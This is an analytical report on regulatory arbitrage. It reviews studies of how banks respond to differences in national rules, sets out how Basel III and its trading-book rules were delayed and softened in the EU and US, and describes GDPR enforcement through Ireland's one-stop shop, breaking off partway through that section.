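The main weakness of the study is selective reporting. Temesvary tested 16 measures of regulation and market structure one at a time against four outcomes (entry, exit and the two kinds of lending), but the tables include only the statistically significant results. With 64 tests at the 10% level, about six would be significant by chance even if regulation had no effect. More than twenty were, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but a reader cannot tell which results are due to chance.

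### What share prices reveal about motive

Karolyi and Taboada applied their share-price test to 7,297 domestic and 916 cross-border bank acquisitions announced between 1995 and 2012. In each acquisition, a buyer with a minority stake or none gained a majority stake.

They first checked whether deals ran from strict countries to lenient ones. For each pair of countries, they calculated the share of all bank acquisitions in one country made by buyers from the other. The average was 0.69%, or about 7 in every 1,000 acquisitions. When the buyer's country had activity limits that were one standard deviation tighter (roughly the difference between Australia and India), the share was about a third higher, or about 9 in every 1,000.

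The second step was to compare the change in each bank's share price over the five days around the announcement with the change predicted from world market movements. The difference is the abnormal return. A high abnormal return fits an escape from costly rules, or better management for the target, and a low or negative one fits reckless risk-taking.

Target banks gained 12.6% when the buyer came from a stricter country and 4.5% when it did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. After Karolyi and Taboada controlled for features of the banks and countries, the relationship was statistically significant but small. An increase of one standard deviation in the overall regulatory difference added 0.17 percentage points to an average return of 8.5%.

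Three further results led the researchers to favour the explanation that banks were escaping costly rules rather than seeking risk. Shares in competing banks did not fall and sometimes rose, though a reckless new rival should have harmed them. Competitors' exposure to market-wide crashes did not increase in the following years. Buyers from strict countries did not seek out the weakest regulators, as Taboada reports in a summary of the final paper. Strict rules at home influenced the deals more than lax rules abroad.

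These results make a purely predatory motive less likely, but the test has gaps. A takeover bid nearly always raises the target's share price because the buyer offers a premium, and the researchers could find the premium for only 41 cross-border deals. Excluding all-cash deals gave similar but smaller results. The buyers' own shares barely moved, which is odd if the buyers were escaping expensive regulation, unless competition between bidders passed the gain to the sellers. Investors can also be wrong, and few shareholders were pricing in the coming crisis when cross-border deals peaked at 94 in 2006.

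The benign reading also combines two conflicting explanations. The buyer may be escaping its home supervisor, or it may be taking that supervisor's discipline abroad and making the target safer, which the researchers call bonding. Both explanations predict a rise in the target's shares, so a regulator cannot tell from the price whether supervision of the merged bank became weaker or stronger.

### Effects on the receiving country

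Later research measured what happened to the countries that received the money. Karolyi, Sedunov and Taboada (2023), in *Cross-Border Bank Flows and Systemic Risk*, studied 86 countries from 1995 to 2018. Their main measure, SRISK, estimates how much capital a bank would lack in a crisis:

SRISK = kD − (1 − k)(1 − LRMES)W

Here D is the bank's debt, W the market value of its shares, k the capital it should have as a fraction of its assets (8%), and LRMES the fraction of its share value it would lose in a crisis. Suppose a bank owes $95 billion, its shares are worth $10 billion, and a crisis would cut their value by 40%. The bank would be left with $6 billion of equity and $101 billion of assets. It would need $8.08 billion of equity to meet the 8% requirement, so its SRISK is $2.08 billion. A country's SRISK is the sum of its banks' figures.

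Foreign bank flows were associated with lower systemic risk in the receiving country, and the reduction was larger when the money came from countries with stronger oversight. Local banks also became more profitable and efficient, and their assets improved in quality. Karolyi and colleagues suggest that lenders from well-regulated countries monitor borrowers more closely or encourage better risk management.

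In an earlier draft with the same title, Karolyi, Sedunov and Taboada (2015) called the evidence for the claim about stricter source countries weak. SRISK is also an imperfect measure because it falls whenever bank shares rise, and foreign money tends to arrive when an economy is doing well and its shares are rising. The draft addressed this by using trade barriers and the failure rate of non-financial mergers to isolate changes in lending that were not caused by the economy's performance. Even a convincing result would cover only the receiving country's banks, and not losses that reach the lender's own country, as the cost of rescuing AIG reached American taxpayers.

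*Supervisory arbitrage and real effects* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025) looks at the firms that borrow. It studies differences in supervision, the work of checking that banks obey the rules, rather than differences in the rules themselves. Suppose a Spanish banking group has subsidiaries in Poland and Chile, and the Spanish supervisor agrees to cooperate with the Polish one. The group then finds it harder to hide risk in Poland, so it has a reason to lend more in Chile. The agreement has no obvious connection with demand for loans in Chile, which makes this a cleaner test than comparing national rules.

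The main analysis covers 1,617 syndicated loans, each made jointly by several banks, to 797 firms between 1995 and 2020. It compares loans to the same firm in the same year from lenders whose groups faced different amounts of cooperation elsewhere. Lenders whose groups faced more of this cooperation made larger and cheaper loans. An increase of one standard deviation in this cooperation cut the typical interest margin from 1.62 percentage points to about 1.2. The firms that gained most had less debt, a lower risk of default or an existing relationship with the bank. Borrowers later invested more and earned higher profits.

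The estimate for loan size is hard to believe. An increase of one standard deviation raised the logarithm of the loan by 3.17, which makes the loan about 24 times as large. At that rate, the typical loan of $230 million would grow to more than $5 billion. The effect remained positive in several checks, but a different measure of cooperation implied loans only about two and a half times as large, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Beck and colleagues warn that gains for borrowers do not make supervisory arbitrage desirable. In a companion study, they found that banking groups also moved risk into the subsidiaries that cooperation agreements did not cover.

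### Rules on paper and rules in use

Most of this research measures strictness with surveys of national regulators that the economists James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine began running in the late 1990s. The surveys have hundreds of questions, mainly about what the law says. The score for supervisory power, for instance, counts legal powers such as the right to stop a dividend or replace directors. A supervisor that has never used these powers scores the same as one that uses them every year. The capital score reflects how the law defines and verifies capital, not how much capital banks have.

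Scores of this kind can detect a content gap between two countries but will miss an enforcement gap. Bank researchers have nothing as direct as the detention rates from port inspections of ships. Temesvary's study is a partial exception, because its score for the power of a country's deposit insurer also includes whether the insurer has ever taken legal action against bank directors. Each extra point on that score raised the chance that an American bank would leave that country by about 3 percentage points, more than doubling it. Karolyi and colleagues added measures of how stable each banking system had been, but stability also depends on the economy and on luck.

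Random errors in the scores would make the effect of regulation look smaller than it is. Houston and colleagues suspected this when a method designed to reduce such errors gave larger estimates. But the errors may not be random, because written rules probably describe actual supervision poorly where courts and officials are weak. Banks there could be responding strongly to lax enforcement even though the regression shows almost no response to the law. That would produce the contrast between strong and weak institutions in the table above even if banks were equally inclined to engage in arbitrage in both settings.

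The surveys also limit which countries researchers can study. Karolyi and Taboada lost 216 cross-border deals, almost a fifth of the total, mostly because they had no regulatory data for places such as Bermuda, the Bahamas and the Netherlands Antilles. Houston and colleagues studied 120 recipients, but not the Cayman Islands or Luxembourg. They also dropped the most extreme changes in claims, about 6% of observations, to limit the effect of outliers. These exclusions are reasonable, but they remove many of the offshore centres and sudden moves that worry regulators most.

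### Reverse causation and tax

Lending can also affect the rules. A government may tighten supervision in response to a rise in foreign lending, which would hide some of the arbitrage. The data would exaggerate arbitrage if a government loosened bank rules while opening its economy and attracted lenders for reasons unrelated to those rules. The timing of the surveys makes these effects harder to separate, because Houston and colleagues applied a survey of the rules at the end of 2002 to every year from 2000 to 2003. A law passed in late 2002 can therefore appear to explain lending in 2001. The researchers got similar results when they moved the dividing dates a year earlier or later.

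They also used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence regulation but should not affect lending in any other way. These included latitude, ethnic diversity and the experience of bank supervisors. Latitude is a poor choice for this model because it never changes and the model already gives each country its own constant. Only the instruments that vary over time can help explain why a country's rules changed. Beck and colleagues' design is more persuasive, because the agreement comes from outside the country where the loan is made.

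Tax is a harder alternative explanation to rule out. Houston and colleagues, Karolyi and Taboada, and Temesvary do not list a bank's tax rate among their controls. The studies of lending include a constant for each country, which removes the effect of any permanent tax advantage. Tax could therefore distort their results only if a government changed its taxes and its bank rules at about the same time, as one trying to attract foreign banks might well do. The analysis of where banks had subsidiaries in 2008 compares countries at a single date, so it cannot remove permanent tax differences in this way, and low taxes could account for some of the effect. The apparent doubling in the chance of a foreign subsidiary is therefore one of the least certain of the large effects.

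### The size of the response and the harm it does

The evidence that banks respond to regulation is fairly strong, since studies of lending, acquisitions and individual banks all find movement in the same direction. For total lending, the response is usually modest compared with other influences. In Houston and colleagues' model, one extra point on a 0-to-4 scale of creditor rights was associated with claims growing about 4.6 percentage points faster, twice the effect of moving across the whole scale of activity limits. The response to regulation can be much larger between countries with good institutions, where a two-point difference in activity limits nearly doubled the average growth rate.

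The size of a movement does not determine its harm, because a small one can do great damage if the risk collects in one firm, and a large one may simply finance good borrowers. The studies disagree about harm. Share prices and SRISK suggest that the arbitrage is benign, but Beck and colleagues note that most earlier papers found that it weakened financial stability. Karolyi and Taboada cite two examples, the first a study of 165 mergers within the EU that found signs that buyers had used them to get more value from government safety nets. The second, a study of more than 2,000 cross-border mergers, found strong evidence of the harmful kind of arbitrage.

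Some of the disagreement may come from treating rules and supervision as the same thing. Steven Ongena, Alexander Popov and Gregory Udell studied European banks' lending in 16 eastern European countries. Banks whose home countries had tighter limits on activities and capital made riskier loans abroad, as the race to the bottom would predict, but banks with stronger supervisors at home took less risk abroad. If this holds more widely, a country that tightens its rules without strengthening its supervisors may lead its banks to take more risk abroad, where they can still lose money.

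## Delay and dilution of Basel III

Banks can also save capital without moving business abroad, if governments postpone or soften a rule they have already agreed. Studies of cross-border lending and acquisitions cannot detect this saving, because no loan or subsidiary changes country. Delays and changes to Basel III have saved banks capital in this way for years. The authorities behind the standard finished the part on trading losses in January 2019 and agreed to apply it from the start of 2022. The United States has yet to adopt that part, and an EU regulation of June 2026 would let European banks avoid any extra capital required by that part until the end of 2029.

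### A standard without legal force

A bank's capital is mainly the money that shareholders have invested or left in the business, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators require more capital for riskier assets by giving each asset a risk weight. A €100 million company loan with a weight of 100% counts in full, while €100 million of mortgages with a weight of 35% counts as €35 million. These weighted amounts add up to the bank's risk-weighted assets, and under Basel III a bank should hold top-quality capital worth 7% of that total, including a 2.5% buffer. The loan therefore needs €7 million of capital and the mortgages €2.45 million. Large banks may estimate some weights with their own models, which gives them a reason to prefer models that produce low weights. Basel III limits the effect with an output floor, which stops a bank's risk-weighted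 assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure that the standard weights would give.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes these standards, brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its charter gives it no supranational authority, and its decisions have no legal force. Members promise to apply the standards to their internationally active banks, but a standard binds a bank only when the bank's own jurisdiction puts it into law. The EU does so through its Capital Requirements Regulation, and the United States through rules that the Federal Reserve writes with two other agencies. The members' promise does not rest on a treaty, unlike a state's duty under the Chicago Convention to notify other states of its differences from an aviation standard.

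### The grades of December 2014

The Committee relies mainly on publicity to discourage members from deviating from its standards. In 2012 it began the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), in which supervisors from other countries compare a member's rules with the Basel text and publish a grade.

| Grade | What the assessors found |
|---|---|
| Compliant | The rules meet every minimum provision, with no material differences |
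| Largely compliant | The rules miss only minor provisions, with limited effect on stability or competition |
| Materially non-compliant | The rules miss key provisions or could materially affect stability or competition |
| Non-compliant | The member has not adopted the rules, or its differences could do severe damage |

In December 2014 the Committee published assessments that graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" and those of the United States "largely compliant".

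The assessors gave twelve of the fourteen parts of the EU's rules one of the top two grades, so the poor result came mainly from the other two, the worse of which covered derivatives. When a client's finances deteriorate, a bank's derivatives contracts with that client lose value even if the client never defaults. The Committee had found that these losses, which bankers call credit valuation adjustments, made up about two-thirds of the losses from weak counterparties in the 2008 crisis. Basel III added a capital charge for them, but the EU exempted contracts with most non-financial companies, pension funds and governments. The assessors graded that part of its rules non-compliant.

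The other part covered banks that use their own models for loans. The assessors objected that these banks could leave government debt out of their models and give it a risk weight of zero. They also objected to a discount on the capital required for loans to small businesses. Basel III had raised the total capital requirement, including the buffer, from 8% of risk-weighted assets to 10.5%. The EU multiplied the requirement on small-business loans by 0.7619, which is 8 divided by 10.5. A €1 million loan with a risk weight of 100% would have needed €105,000 of capital under Basel III, but with the discount it needed €80,000, the same as before. The EU would use the same method on a larger scale in 2026.

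The American rules departed furthest from the standard on securitisations, which are bonds backed by pools of loans. Basel let banks use credit ratings to set capital for these bonds. Congress had forbidden regulators to rely on ratings after the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage bonds that collapsed, so the American rules used a formula instead. For some bonds, the formula required less capital than Basel did. The ban also affected the standard treatment of bonds that banks hold for trading. Congress was trying to correct a failure of the earlier system, whereas Europe's small-business discount was meant to protect a favoured kind of lending from the reform.

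The EU did not change course after receiving the grade. A 2019 law raised the maximum loan eligible for the full small-business discount from €1.5 million to €2.5 million, gave a smaller discount above that amount and added another for infrastructure. The exemption for derivatives also survived the next revision. In 2026 the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* stated that the EU had "fully implemented" all the other Basel III standards since January 2025. The statement is accurate about the timetable, but it is hard to accept as a description of what the EU's rules contain.

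A bad grade has no consequence comparable to a place on the Paris Black List or an ICAO finding of a significant safety concern. No state shut out European banks because of one, and it seems unlikely that any would have. Like the surveys of national regulators, the assessments covered written rules but not supervision. The 2014 grades also did not cover the trading rules that have caused most of the trouble since, because the Committee first published those rules in 2016.

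### Whether a strict rule can excuse a lax one

The assessors do not let a tough rule in one area make up for a weak one in another, unless the tough rule addresses the same deviation. American banks think this is unfair. The United States has gone beyond the Basel minimum in several ways. It set higher surcharges for its largest banks and a higher leverage ratio, which is capital as a share of total assets regardless of risk. It also runs annual stress tests that feed into each bank's capital requirement. The Dodd-Frank Act prevents a large bank from using its own models to reduce its requirement below what the ordinary American approach would give. This amounts to a floor of 100%, compared with Basel's 72.5%, although the American floor is calculated with cruder risk weights.

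The banks conclude that regulators should compare how much capital banks end up with. In an invented example, two banks have identical assets, worth 100 after Basel's risk weights. An American deviation reduces the figure to 95 for one of them, but its regulator requires 12%, so it holds 11.4. The other follows Basel's weights exactly and faces a requirement of 10%, so it holds 10. The bank whose rule deviates from Basel could therefore be the safer of the two.

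The Committee did some work of this kind in 2013, when it asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans with their own models. The differences between models were large enough to move some banks' reported capital ratios two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. Two banks under identically worded rules could therefore differ by more than the two in the example above, and comparing legal texts would not reveal the difference.

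Total capital is still an incomplete test, because risk weights also influence which assets a bank buys. An asset with too low a weight requires too little capital, and a general surcharge raises the requirement for all assets without making that one less attractive compared with the rest. AIG's European customers met their total requirements while depending on one weak seller of protection. The American version of the argument also relies on extra strictness that may not last. Regulators lowered the additional leverage requirement for the largest banks in late 2025, and the Federal Reserve intends to revise those banks' surcharge when it completes Basel III. A bank cannot rely on the surcharge as compensation for lighter rules elsewhere while lobbying to reduce it.

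### The trading-book rules, date by date

The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB) sets capital for losses on shares, bonds and derivatives that banks hold to trade. Before 2008, banks based this capital on value at risk, typically the loss they expected to exceed on only one day in a hundred. Value at risk does not measure how large the loss is on that day. If one trading desk loses €11 million on such a day and another loses €100 million, both can have a value at risk of €10 million. The FRTB replaces value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst outcomes, which is far higher for the second desk.

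The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB) also sets conditions on banks' use of their own risk models. Each trading desk must show that its risk model explains the profits and losses that its pricing systems calculate. A desk that fails must use the standardised approach, which often requires more capital. If a bank cannot find enough real prices for something that affects a trade's value, it must hold separate capital for that "non-modellable" risk. The FRTB also tightens the boundary between assets held for trading and those held for the long term, because banks had engaged in regulatory arbitrage within a single company by placing an asset in whichever book needed less capital.

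| Date of decision | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Basel Committee | Final text, to start on 1 January 2022 |
| March 2020 | Basel Committee | Start moves to 1 January 2023 because of the pandemic |
| July 2023 | US agencies | First proposal, to start in July 2025 |
| July 2024 | EU | Start moves from 1 January 2025 to 1 January 2026 |
| January 2025 | UK | Start moves to 1 January 2027 |
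| June 2025 | EU | Start moves to 1 January 2027 |
| July 2025 | UK | Proposal to delay the rules on internal models to 2028 |
| March 2026 | US agencies | New proposal, with no clear start date |
| June 2026 | EU | Start stays at 1 January 2027, with a multiplier until the end of 2029 |

The pandemic postponement was the only delay that applied to everyone. After that, each authority set its own start date. Canada and Japan had their rules in force by the end of March 2024, a little over a year late, and Switzerland followed in January 2025.

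When EU legislators made the FRTB binding in 2024, they anticipated that other countries might be slow. They let the Commission postpone the rules for up to two years and amend them for up to three if other countries deviated significantly. The Commission postponed them twice, by a year each time. *Delegated Regulation Amending CRR Postponing Application Date of Own Funds Requirement* (2024), by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the first postponement appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 31 October 2024, two months before the rules would otherwise have applied. The firm's *Delegated Regulation delaying application date of own funds requirements for market risk* (2025) reports that the second appeared on 19 September 2025, again only a few months ahead, so banks had to prepare for a start date they had good reason to expect would change.

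By then the Commission had used up its power to delay the rule. With the United States still to act, it turned to amending the rule's content, which it still had the power to do.

### The American proposals of 2023 and 2026

The three American banking agencies published their first proposal to implement the final Basel III package in July 2023. They estimated that it would raise the capital requirements of the affected bank holding companies by 16% in total, and by about 19% for the largest. Banks fought the proposal with an unusually public campaign, including television advertisements. They argued, among other things, that the agencies had gone further than Basel required and further than the EU or Britain planned to go. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a revision that would have raised requirements for the eight largest banks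 by 9%, but the agencies never issued it.

Michelle Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 proposal, took over Barr's supervisory role in 2025. In March 2026 the agencies issued three new notices that rescinded the 2023 plan, according to *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), an approving account from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government. The new plan would reduce banks' capital requirements by about 5%, according to *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

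A bank that needed $100 billion of capital would therefore have needed about $116 billion under the first plan and would need $95 billion under the third. This comparison is rough because the estimates cover different groups of banks and different packages of rules. American banks might not hold less against trading losses, since the requirement for trading could rise while larger cuts elsewhere reduced the total. This matters in Europe because the Commission's case depends on what American banks must hold for trading.

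The process is nearly finished. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported testimony from Bowman that the Federal Reserve was preparing to complete both the Basel rules and the surcharge for the largest banks. Gayed (2026) reports in an investor newsletter, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, that the board has scheduled its vote for 10 December 2026. 中财网 adds that the industry expects few changes from the March version. The other two agencies must also adopt the rules they proposed jointly, and approval will be of limited use to other countries without a start date.

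### How the European multiplier works

The Commission adopted its third measure on 4 June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) applies the FRTB from 1 January 2027 but changes it in more than a dozen ways until 31 December 2029. Some changes loosen the tests for internal models:

- A desk that fails to show that its model explains its profits can keep using the model, and the test serves only for monitoring.
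- Two real prices in a year can be enough to make a risk "modellable".
- Banks need not hold capital in their models against default by highly rated governments.

The second change has a safeguard. A bank with few prices for an asset must assume that the asset would take longer to sell, and it calculates the period in days by dividing 250 by the number of prices. With five prices the result is 50 days, which the bank rounds up to 60, the next step on a fixed scale. A longer period means a larger possible loss, so the bank must hold more capital. The change therefore replaces a penalty with a smaller one that depends on how many prices the bank has.

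For banks on the standardised approach, the regulation cuts the main component of the requirement by 10%. It also removes a charge on a few complicated products, including options that the holder can exercise on any of several set dates.

The overall multiplier then takes care of whatever increase remains. It is optional, and each bank calculates its own:

multiplier = old requirement ÷ new requirement after the other reliefs

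The old requirement is what the bank would have needed under the rules in force on 8 July 2024. The bank multiplies its new requirement by the result, which brings it back to the old one. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) notes that this step comes last, after the output floor and the other reliefs. Two invented banks show the effect, with amounts in millions of euros.

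| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Old requirement | 100 | 100 |
| New requirement before reliefs | 147 | 107 |
| New requirement after reliefs | 135 | 97 |
| Multiplier | 0.741 | None |
| Binding requirement | 100 | 97 |

Bank A's new requirement is 147, made up of 120 from the main component and 27 from others. The 10% reduction takes 12 off the main component, which lowers the total to 135. The multiplier is the old requirement of 100 divided by 135, or 0.741, and it brings the total back to 100. The FRTB therefore applies to Bank A in law but adds nothing to its capital requirement before 2030. The 10% reduction makes no difference to Bank A, because the multiplier would have brought 147 down to 100 without it.

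Bank B benefits from the reduction. Its main component falls from 100 to 90 and the others add 7, so it needs 97, less than before. It has no increase to offset and cannot use the multiplier, but it keeps the saving. For eligible banks, the binding requirement is in effect the lower of the old one and the softened new one. The reform can therefore reduce these banks' total capital for trading risk, even though the Basel Committee designed it after finding that banks had held too little.

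The multiplier also preserves the old incentives. If Bank A makes a trade in an obscure credit product that adds 2 to its requirement under the old rules and 10 under the new, the two totals become 102 and 145. At the next quarterly recalculation, the multiplier falls to 0.703 and the binding requirement becomes 102. The trade therefore raises Bank A's requirement by 2, as it would have without the FRTB. A major aim of the reform was to improve the capital charges for individual risks, but a bank with the multiplier can ignore the new charges when it decides what to buy.

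The old rules are at least better than those of 2008. In 2009 the Committee agreed an emergency revision, known as Basel 2.5, that made banks add capital based on a period of market stress. Bank A's 100 includes that revision, which the multiplier leaves in place while postponing the second round of reform.

A bank that uses the multiplier must calculate both requirements, keep reporting the old one to supervisors and publicly disclose that it uses the multiplier. It may stop using the multiplier at any time but cannot start again. A bank whose capital requirement would rise only slightly may decide that the capital saved does not justify three years of double calculation.

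The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had three months to object and could extend that period by another three, to early December. Roux (2026) reported in *EU Basel III rules offset provision expected to pass scrutiny period unopposed* on 4 September that the initial period would probably end the next day without opposition from either.

The boundary between the two books needed a different fix because the Commission's power to amend did not allow it to suspend all of the boundary rules. Banks therefore faced having to sort their assets one way for the new law and another way for the multiplier. A&O Shearman's *EBA no-action letter and technical considerations* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national supervisors, recommended that they not prioritise enforcing those rules if the June regulation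 took effect. The Commission plans to propose a change to the law in the first quarter of 2027, after the rules start to apply. Leaving part of the law unenforced across the Union is more orderly than the enforcement gaps in ship and aircraft registration, because it is public and applies equally to all banks. But it suspends the rules against moving assets between books, and preventing such moves was one of the FRTB's main purposes.

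The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a bank lobby group, supported starting in January 2027 with a multiplier that offsets the increases (AFME, 2026). But its headline described the regulation as "delaying implementation", which is a fairer description for a bank in A's position than the Commission's "temporary adjustments".

### Each authority waits for the others

The European Commission gave much the same reason each time. When it first postponed the FRTB, it noted that Canada and Japan had adopted the rules but the United States had not and had been unclear about when it would. In 2025 it said other jurisdictions were still making no progress. In 2026 there was some progress, including the British dates and the new American proposal, but the Commission cited both countries' delays and deviations, particularly the American ones, as grounds for softening the rule.

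The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, had also postponed the final Basel III package, from January 2025 to July 2025, then to January 2026 and then to January 2027. It gave uncertainty about American timing as a main reason for the last delay, along with competitiveness and growth. It justified the later start for internal models in a similar way. The EU cited both the British and the American delays, and American banks had used the lighter plans in Europe as an argument against the 2023 proposal.

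The Commission's regulation covers points on which other jurisdictions are "extremely likely" to deviate, as well as those on which they already have. For carbon permits, the Commission relied on conversations and consultations suggesting that others "might" make a similar change. An authority that copies what it expects others to do can start a deviation as well as follow one. If the United States later adopts the same relief and cites the EU, each will have justified the relief by pointing to the other, and neither will have had to defend it on its merits.

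Delay also makes the standard harder to apply. Banks need real prices to show that a risk is modellable, and they had expected to buy much of this data from specialist firms that pool prices from many banks. Those firms have had little reason to build the service because few banks worldwide have adopted the new models and major jurisdictions have been late. With less data, more risks count as non-modellable, and the capital requirement is higher than the Committee intended. The European Commission gives this as one of its better reasons for relief, although earlier postponements, including its own, partly caused the data shortage.

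The authorities describe something closer to what game theorists call an assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma of the race to the bottom, in which each state gains by loosening its rules whatever the other does. Suppose each of two states scores 4 if both adopt the standard, 2 if both wait, 3 if it waits while the other adopts, and 1 if it adopts alone. A state that expects the other to adopt does best by adopting, since 4 beats 3, and one that expects the other to wait does best by waiting, since 2 beats 1. A believable adoption date would then solve the problem without forcing either state. In a prisoner's dilemma the date would achieve nothing, because if one state kept to it, the other would wait and win business from it.

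If the EU and Britain apply the full standard once America has started to, their stated reason was probably the real one. The early signs are mixed. In May 2026 Wilkes (2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*) reported that the Commission would begin work later in the year on new rules to keep EU banks level with American ones. Permanent changes would turn a temporary response to delay into a lasting difference from the standard. But the final reforms may be tighter than the temporary ones in one respect. On 3 December Wilkes (2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*) reported that the Commission would probably drop a rebate for the standardised approach. Dealers want a new allowance to reflect that losses in different kinds of asset seldom occur together.

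The pressure has spread to the output floor. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that American regulators have rejected Basel's version, which leaves the EU with awkward choices about its own. France's banking supervisor wants permanent changes to the European floor, but supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting the push for relief, according to *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026). The disagreement suggests that governments do not simply give way to their banks. It also shows that an American decision can reopen a rule that has applied in Europe since January 2025.

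### The case for adopting on time

The level-playing-field argument starts from how banks compete for large clients. A multinational company can easily buy a swap from a bank in Paris or one in New York, so a difference in cost can shift the business quickly. If a portfolio of trades needs €10 million of capital under the old rules and €13.5 million under the new, and shareholders expect a return of 10% a year, the bank must earn an extra €350,000 a year. A rival still under the old rules can offer the client a better price. Europe then loses the business and the risk moves to a bank with less capital against it, so the world's banks are no safer.

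This is a serious argument, and a bank can make it without leaving or threatening to leave. UBS had to suggest that it might move its headquarters, whereas a French bank can point to clients who might go elsewhere. But the argument is strongest for trades that cross borders easily, and trading is a modest part of most European banks' risks. If trading risk accounts for 5% of a bank's total requirement, increasing that part by 35% raises the total by 1.75%. The share is much higher for a handful of large dealers, which are the banks with American rivals, but the multiplier is also available to many banks that have few such rivals.

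Foreign banks' EU subsidiaries must meet EU capital requirements, so the European rule would also have applied to some of the American competition, although the parent banks could have tried to book more trades outside the EU. These subsidiaries can also use the multiplier, so a measure to protect European banks from American competitors also reduces capital requirements for those competitors' EU subsidiaries.

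The design's more basic weakness is that it ties European banks to the EU's old requirement, when a level playing field would tie them to whatever American banks have to hold. If the United States starts its rules in 2028 and they require 110 for a portfolio like Bank A's, Bank A will still need only 100 until the end of 2029, and European banks will then have the advantage. The Commission chose a fixed period to give banks certainty. A multiplier that ended when the American rules began would have fitted its stated purpose better, and one that rose each year would have let banks build up capital in the meantime.

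If a European bank fails, most of the cost falls on European creditors, depositors and perhaps taxpayers, whatever capital rules apply in the United States. A state can therefore gain from a safer banking system even if it adopts the standard alone. But it may also lose some trading business and come to depend on foreign dealers who could withdraw in a crisis. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how much business would move, and the Commission's regulation contains no estimate of that.

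Canada and Japan are the closest thing to a test of what happens when countries go first. The Committee had graded both countries' earlier capital rules "compliant", and both applied the FRTB without waiting for the United States, even though Canadian banks compete with neighbouring American ones. This disproves the claim that no country with large international banks could go first, but it doesn't show that doing so cost the banks nothing. Canada's few big banks have a secure and profitable home market that can cover higher trading costs, and Japan's largest banks earn much of their income from lending. A proper test would compare, for each product, how Canadian and Japanese banks' share of international trading changed after 2024 with the change for banks from countries that waited.

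Canada adopted the standards early but has also delayed part of them. Its regulator raised the output floor in stages to 67.5%, then in February 2025 postponed the remaining increases indefinitely, citing uncertainty about when other countries would act. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, both already subject to the FRTB, suggested at a conference in September 2026 that their regulators could still follow the softer American rules on models. Both banks had chosen the standardised approach over internal models, which the FRTB had made very demanding to use.

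## Data protection enforcement in Ireland and the design of the EU AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied with the same wording in every member state since 25 May 2018. A company therefore cannot gain much from weaker national versions of the law or slow legislatures, as banks could with Basel III. It can still end up with a regulator that enforces the rules more slowly or leniently than others. Critics have long said this of the regulator in Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters.

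### One lead authority for each company

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles personal data in several EU countries deals mainly with one lead authority, as *One Stop Shop (OSS)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains. The lead authority is the data protection regulator in the country of the company's main establishment. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data and can put those decisions into effect.

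A company that can choose its main establishment can choose its regulator. The definition of "main establishment" limits that choice, as the "genuine link" was meant to do for ships, and regulators have enforced the definition more firmly. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million without waiting for Ireland, because Google's Irish company did not then make the decisions about the data processing at issue. According to National Law Review, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, held in an opinion of 13 February 2024 that a company that makes these decisions outside the EU has no main establishment and cannot use the one-stop shop. Every national authority can then investigate it separately.

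McDonagh considers it debatable whether the Board is right (*European Data Protection Board clarifies the one-stop-shop test*), but the Irish regulator's head of legal holds a view similar to the Board's, that the main establishment must play a genuine decision-making role (Global Data Review's *Identifying "genuine" main establishment key, says Irish enforcer legal chief*). Like the European Central Bank's rule against empty shells, the test requires a company to put people with real authority in the country whose supervision it wants. This is awkward for a company that makes its important product decisions in California.

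### Why the companies were in Dublin

ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* attributes the cluster of companies in Ireland to favourable tax. Recording Law's *Ireland Data Privacy Laws* (2026) cites both the 12.5% corporate tax rate and an educated, English-speaking workforce. Privacy enforcement was probably not the original motive, because Apple opened a plant in Cork in 1980, Google chose Dublin for its European headquarters in 2003, and Facebook followed in 2008, all before the European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012.

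The regulator may have mattered more to companies that chose a base later. Michalsons, a law firm, advised organisations from outside the EU to make Ireland their one-stop shop. The first of its six reasons was the quality of the regulator, whose head at the time, Helen Dixon, it described as "practical". This does not prove that any client moved because of the regulator.

A company's reason for choosing Ireland makes little difference to the people whose data it holds. As with aircraft registered abroad for tax reasons, a company that came for the tax rate gets the same supervision as one that came for the regulator. Ireland has little more than 1% of the EU's population, but ITPro reports that it received 21% of the complaints that national authorities referred to one another. Figures from the Irish regulator, reported by Pinsent Masons, show that 588 of its 969 cross-border cases began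 with complaints in other member states. Most of these complainants had no say in who ran the Irish regulator or how much money it received.

### How other authorities can overrule a draft

The GDPR gives those other countries a way to correct the lead authority, which has no close equivalent in shipping or aviation. The procedure has four steps:

1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
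2. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection.
3. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, it refers the dispute to the Board, which normally decides by a two-thirds majority within one or two months.
4. The Board's decision binds the lead authority, which must issue a final decision in line with it.

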